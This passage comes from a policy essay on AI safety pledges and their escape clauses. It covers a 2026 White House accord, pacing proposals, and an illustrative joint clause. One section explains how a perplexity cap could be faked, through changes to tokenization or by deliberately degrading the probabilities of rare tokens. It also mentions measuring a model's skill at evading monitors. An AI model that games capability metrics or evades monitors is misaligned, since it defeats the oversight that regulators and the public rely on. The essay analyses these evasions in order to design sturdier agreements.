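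The clause's mechanism worked as designed, despite the opposition of two permanent members, but its timing was poor. Iran had been over the limits for six years, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. Because the snapback was all or nothing, it was too severe a response to any one small step, and it came late for all of them. The right to use it was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, which gave the Europeans a reason to act in August even if waiting might have helped the talks.

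Iran did not return to compliance after the sanctions returned. Similarly, a snapback in an AI pledge could restore a company's duty to test its next model but couldn't undo a release it had already made.

### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, asks each company for four layers of controls:

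1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and sees that problems are fixed.

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as "deliberately light-touch". Neither account mentions an end date, a penalty, a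 notice period or a procedure for leaving.

Those omissions matter less than they would in a stricter pledge, because the accord requires so little. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a control becomes too expensive, the company can replace it with a cheaper one and ask the auditor to confirm that it works. As Mascellino summarises it, the accord sets no danger level at which a company must hold a model back.

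The commitment is joint only in that the companies signed the same document. If one company fails to meet its duties, the others' duties stay the same, and no duty depends on enough companies taking part. The president's signature does not exempt the companies' meetings from competition law.

The accord may still prove useful. If the auditors and board committees are created, a later pledge could give them firmer commitments to judge. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Nobody from China, the most likely outsider, signed. That will not change, since The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported three days later that the president opposed such cooperation.

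### The pacing proposals

Amodei's September essay set out a more ambitious plan in three steps. First, evaluators with the same access as employees would work inside each company and check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Starting with evaluators makes sense for exit terms, since a clause that depends on a rival's conduct is of little use until somebody can observe that conduct.

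In November Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation. One would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to research more capable ones, compared with Anthropic's own 14-day wait (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). The gap may roughly indicate how much more restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise when its rivals have to match it. Parekh also reported that Amodei called Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company can end them without breaking its word.

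OpenAI's proposal came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested "common limits" on how capable models may become. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave the idea a broader justification in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

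As with Anthropic's release halt, the companies could bring about the event that ends each limit, so they would be tempted to declare too early that it had happened. Somebody independent would have to decide whether it had. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki named nobody to do this.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that "no one knows" what pacing means in operation, which was fair in mid-November. A few days later, Pachocki partly answered the complaint by proposing a specific quantity to limit.

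### Why perplexity is easy to fake

That number is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A text consists of tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. Averaged over N tokens, the log-perplexity, or loss, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

A lower loss means better prediction, and usually a more capable model. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative abilities to appear when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. If he was using natural logarithms, a model at that loss gives the correct token a typical probability of about one half.

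A company that wants to stay under a capability limit has to keep its loss from falling too low, so it has an incentive to make its model look worse. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,260. The first company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and reports a loss of 0.97 per token, while the second divides it into 1,800 and reports 0.70. Only the second has reached Pachocki's window, and it could leave by using longer tokens. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix this particular problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a text fairly easily.

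They also describe a cruder trick. A company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would catch that, but subtler versions could work. If one token in a thousand gets a probability so low that its loss is 100, the average loss rises by about 0.1, which is five times the width of Pachocki's window.

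Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three drawbacks of using loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports them in detail. A developer can easily worsen a model's loss without weakening the model. Loss also doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a general index of capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Finally, a cap on loss alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models.

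Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also notes from the same figures that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a cap would miss. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doesn't take for granted, a perfectly enforced cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

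An escape trigger is even more vulnerable to faking than a limit, because a company under a limit needs only to make its own model look weak, while a company that wants to escape can also try to make a rival look dangerous. If a company can easily fake its way around a limit or rewrite its framework, it won't accept the consequences of using an escape clause.

Kaplan would add measures of overall ability after training, of a model's skill at evading monitors, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies could manipulate some of these too, but combining measures makes a limit harder to avoid if any one of them can trigger it. Suppose a company has an independent 50% chance of faking each of four measures. To avoid such a limit it must fake all four, and it has a 6% chance of doing so. If the limit applies only when all four measures reach it, faking one is enough, and the chance of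 avoiding it rises to 94%. An escape clause, by contrast, should open only when every measure supports it.

The companies will also have to give up some secrecy. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. Within two weeks, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in return, though no agreement required it.

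Larsen and colleagues, who support the proposal despite its flaws, warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the cap held, and could use them all at once when it lifted or when one company broke it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit that research too. A pact could also raise the cap in small steps, so that companies would gain little by waiting for any particular date.

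### An illustrative joint clause

The clause below comes from a pledge invented for illustration, in which five developers promise not to release any model above a capability limit until an outside evaluator has approved its safeguards.

1. A member may ask the evaluator to confirm that a developer outside the pledge has released a model above the limit without equivalent safeguards. The members appoint the evaluator together, and no single member can dismiss it.
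2. If the evaluator confirms this, any member may suspend its duty to wait for approval, 30 days after publishing a notice with its reasons.
3. During a suspension, every member keeps a fixed floor: its protections against chemical, biological and cyber misuse, its security for model weights, and the evaluator's access.
4. A suspension lapses after 90 days and the full duty returns, unless the evaluator finds that the trigger still applies and renews it.

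The clause works best when an outsider releases a stronger model, because the evaluator can test a released model directly and members don't have to speculate about a rival's secret work. If testing takes two weeks, members can suspend their duty on day 44, and the suspension lapses on day 134. All five gain this right on the same day, so none falls behind the others. They still lose six weeks to the outsider, about as long as Anthropic's pretraining delay.

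A member could try to create the trigger condition by licensing its technology to a company outside the pledge. The evaluator would therefore have to disregard any model that a member helped build.

*A member cheats secretly.* The clause is nearly useless because its trigger covers only outsiders and nobody else knows about the breach. The agreement has to rely on detection instead. If cheating earns a company $0.5 billion a month and the evaluator has a 10% chance of noticing it each month, the company cheats for ten months on average and makes $5 billion. The penalty has to exceed that to deter cheating. Raising the monthly chance of detection to 25% cuts the expected gain to $2 billion, and is probably easier than getting a company to agree in advance to a penalty of more than $5 billion.

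Once the evaluator finds that a member has cheated, honest members will want relief quickly, but letting all of them drop their safeguards would only add to the carelessness. The pledge needs a separate rule that makes the offender withdraw its model and suspends its access to shared data until it complies. If it refuses, the others can expel it, and it then counts as an outsider under the clause.

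Companies may raise false alarms, because rumours of a rival's breakthrough are common and most companies can't check them. Suppose members report ten alarms, of which two are real. If each company judged for itself, members might suspend their duties all ten times. An evaluator that confirms 90% of real alarms and 10% of false ones would allow, on average, 1.8 justified suspensions and 0.8 unjustified ones, so about 31% of suspensions would be mistakes. If outsiders used the 30 days' notice to expose half of those mistakes, the share would fall to about 18%. The floor limits the harm from the remaining mistaken suspensions, which lapse after 90 days without anyone having to admit an error.

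If an outsider with poor safeguards takes the lead and keeps it, the trigger never goes away. The evaluator would renew the suspension every 90 days, and only the pledge's floor would still apply. As with a priced clause, adjusting the terms cannot make a temporary escape fit a permanent shock. A limit of two renewals would at least force the members to decide, after 270 days, whether to write a new pledge or end the old one. The problem might arise soon. Parekh relays Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

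The clause gives no relief to a member that loses its lead to another member, because a careful rival doesn't trigger it. This exclusion is right, since otherwise any company that fell behind could loosen its safeguards. But the member that lost its lead has the strongest reason to leave, and if its departure brings membership below the threshold, the pledge ends for the other four.
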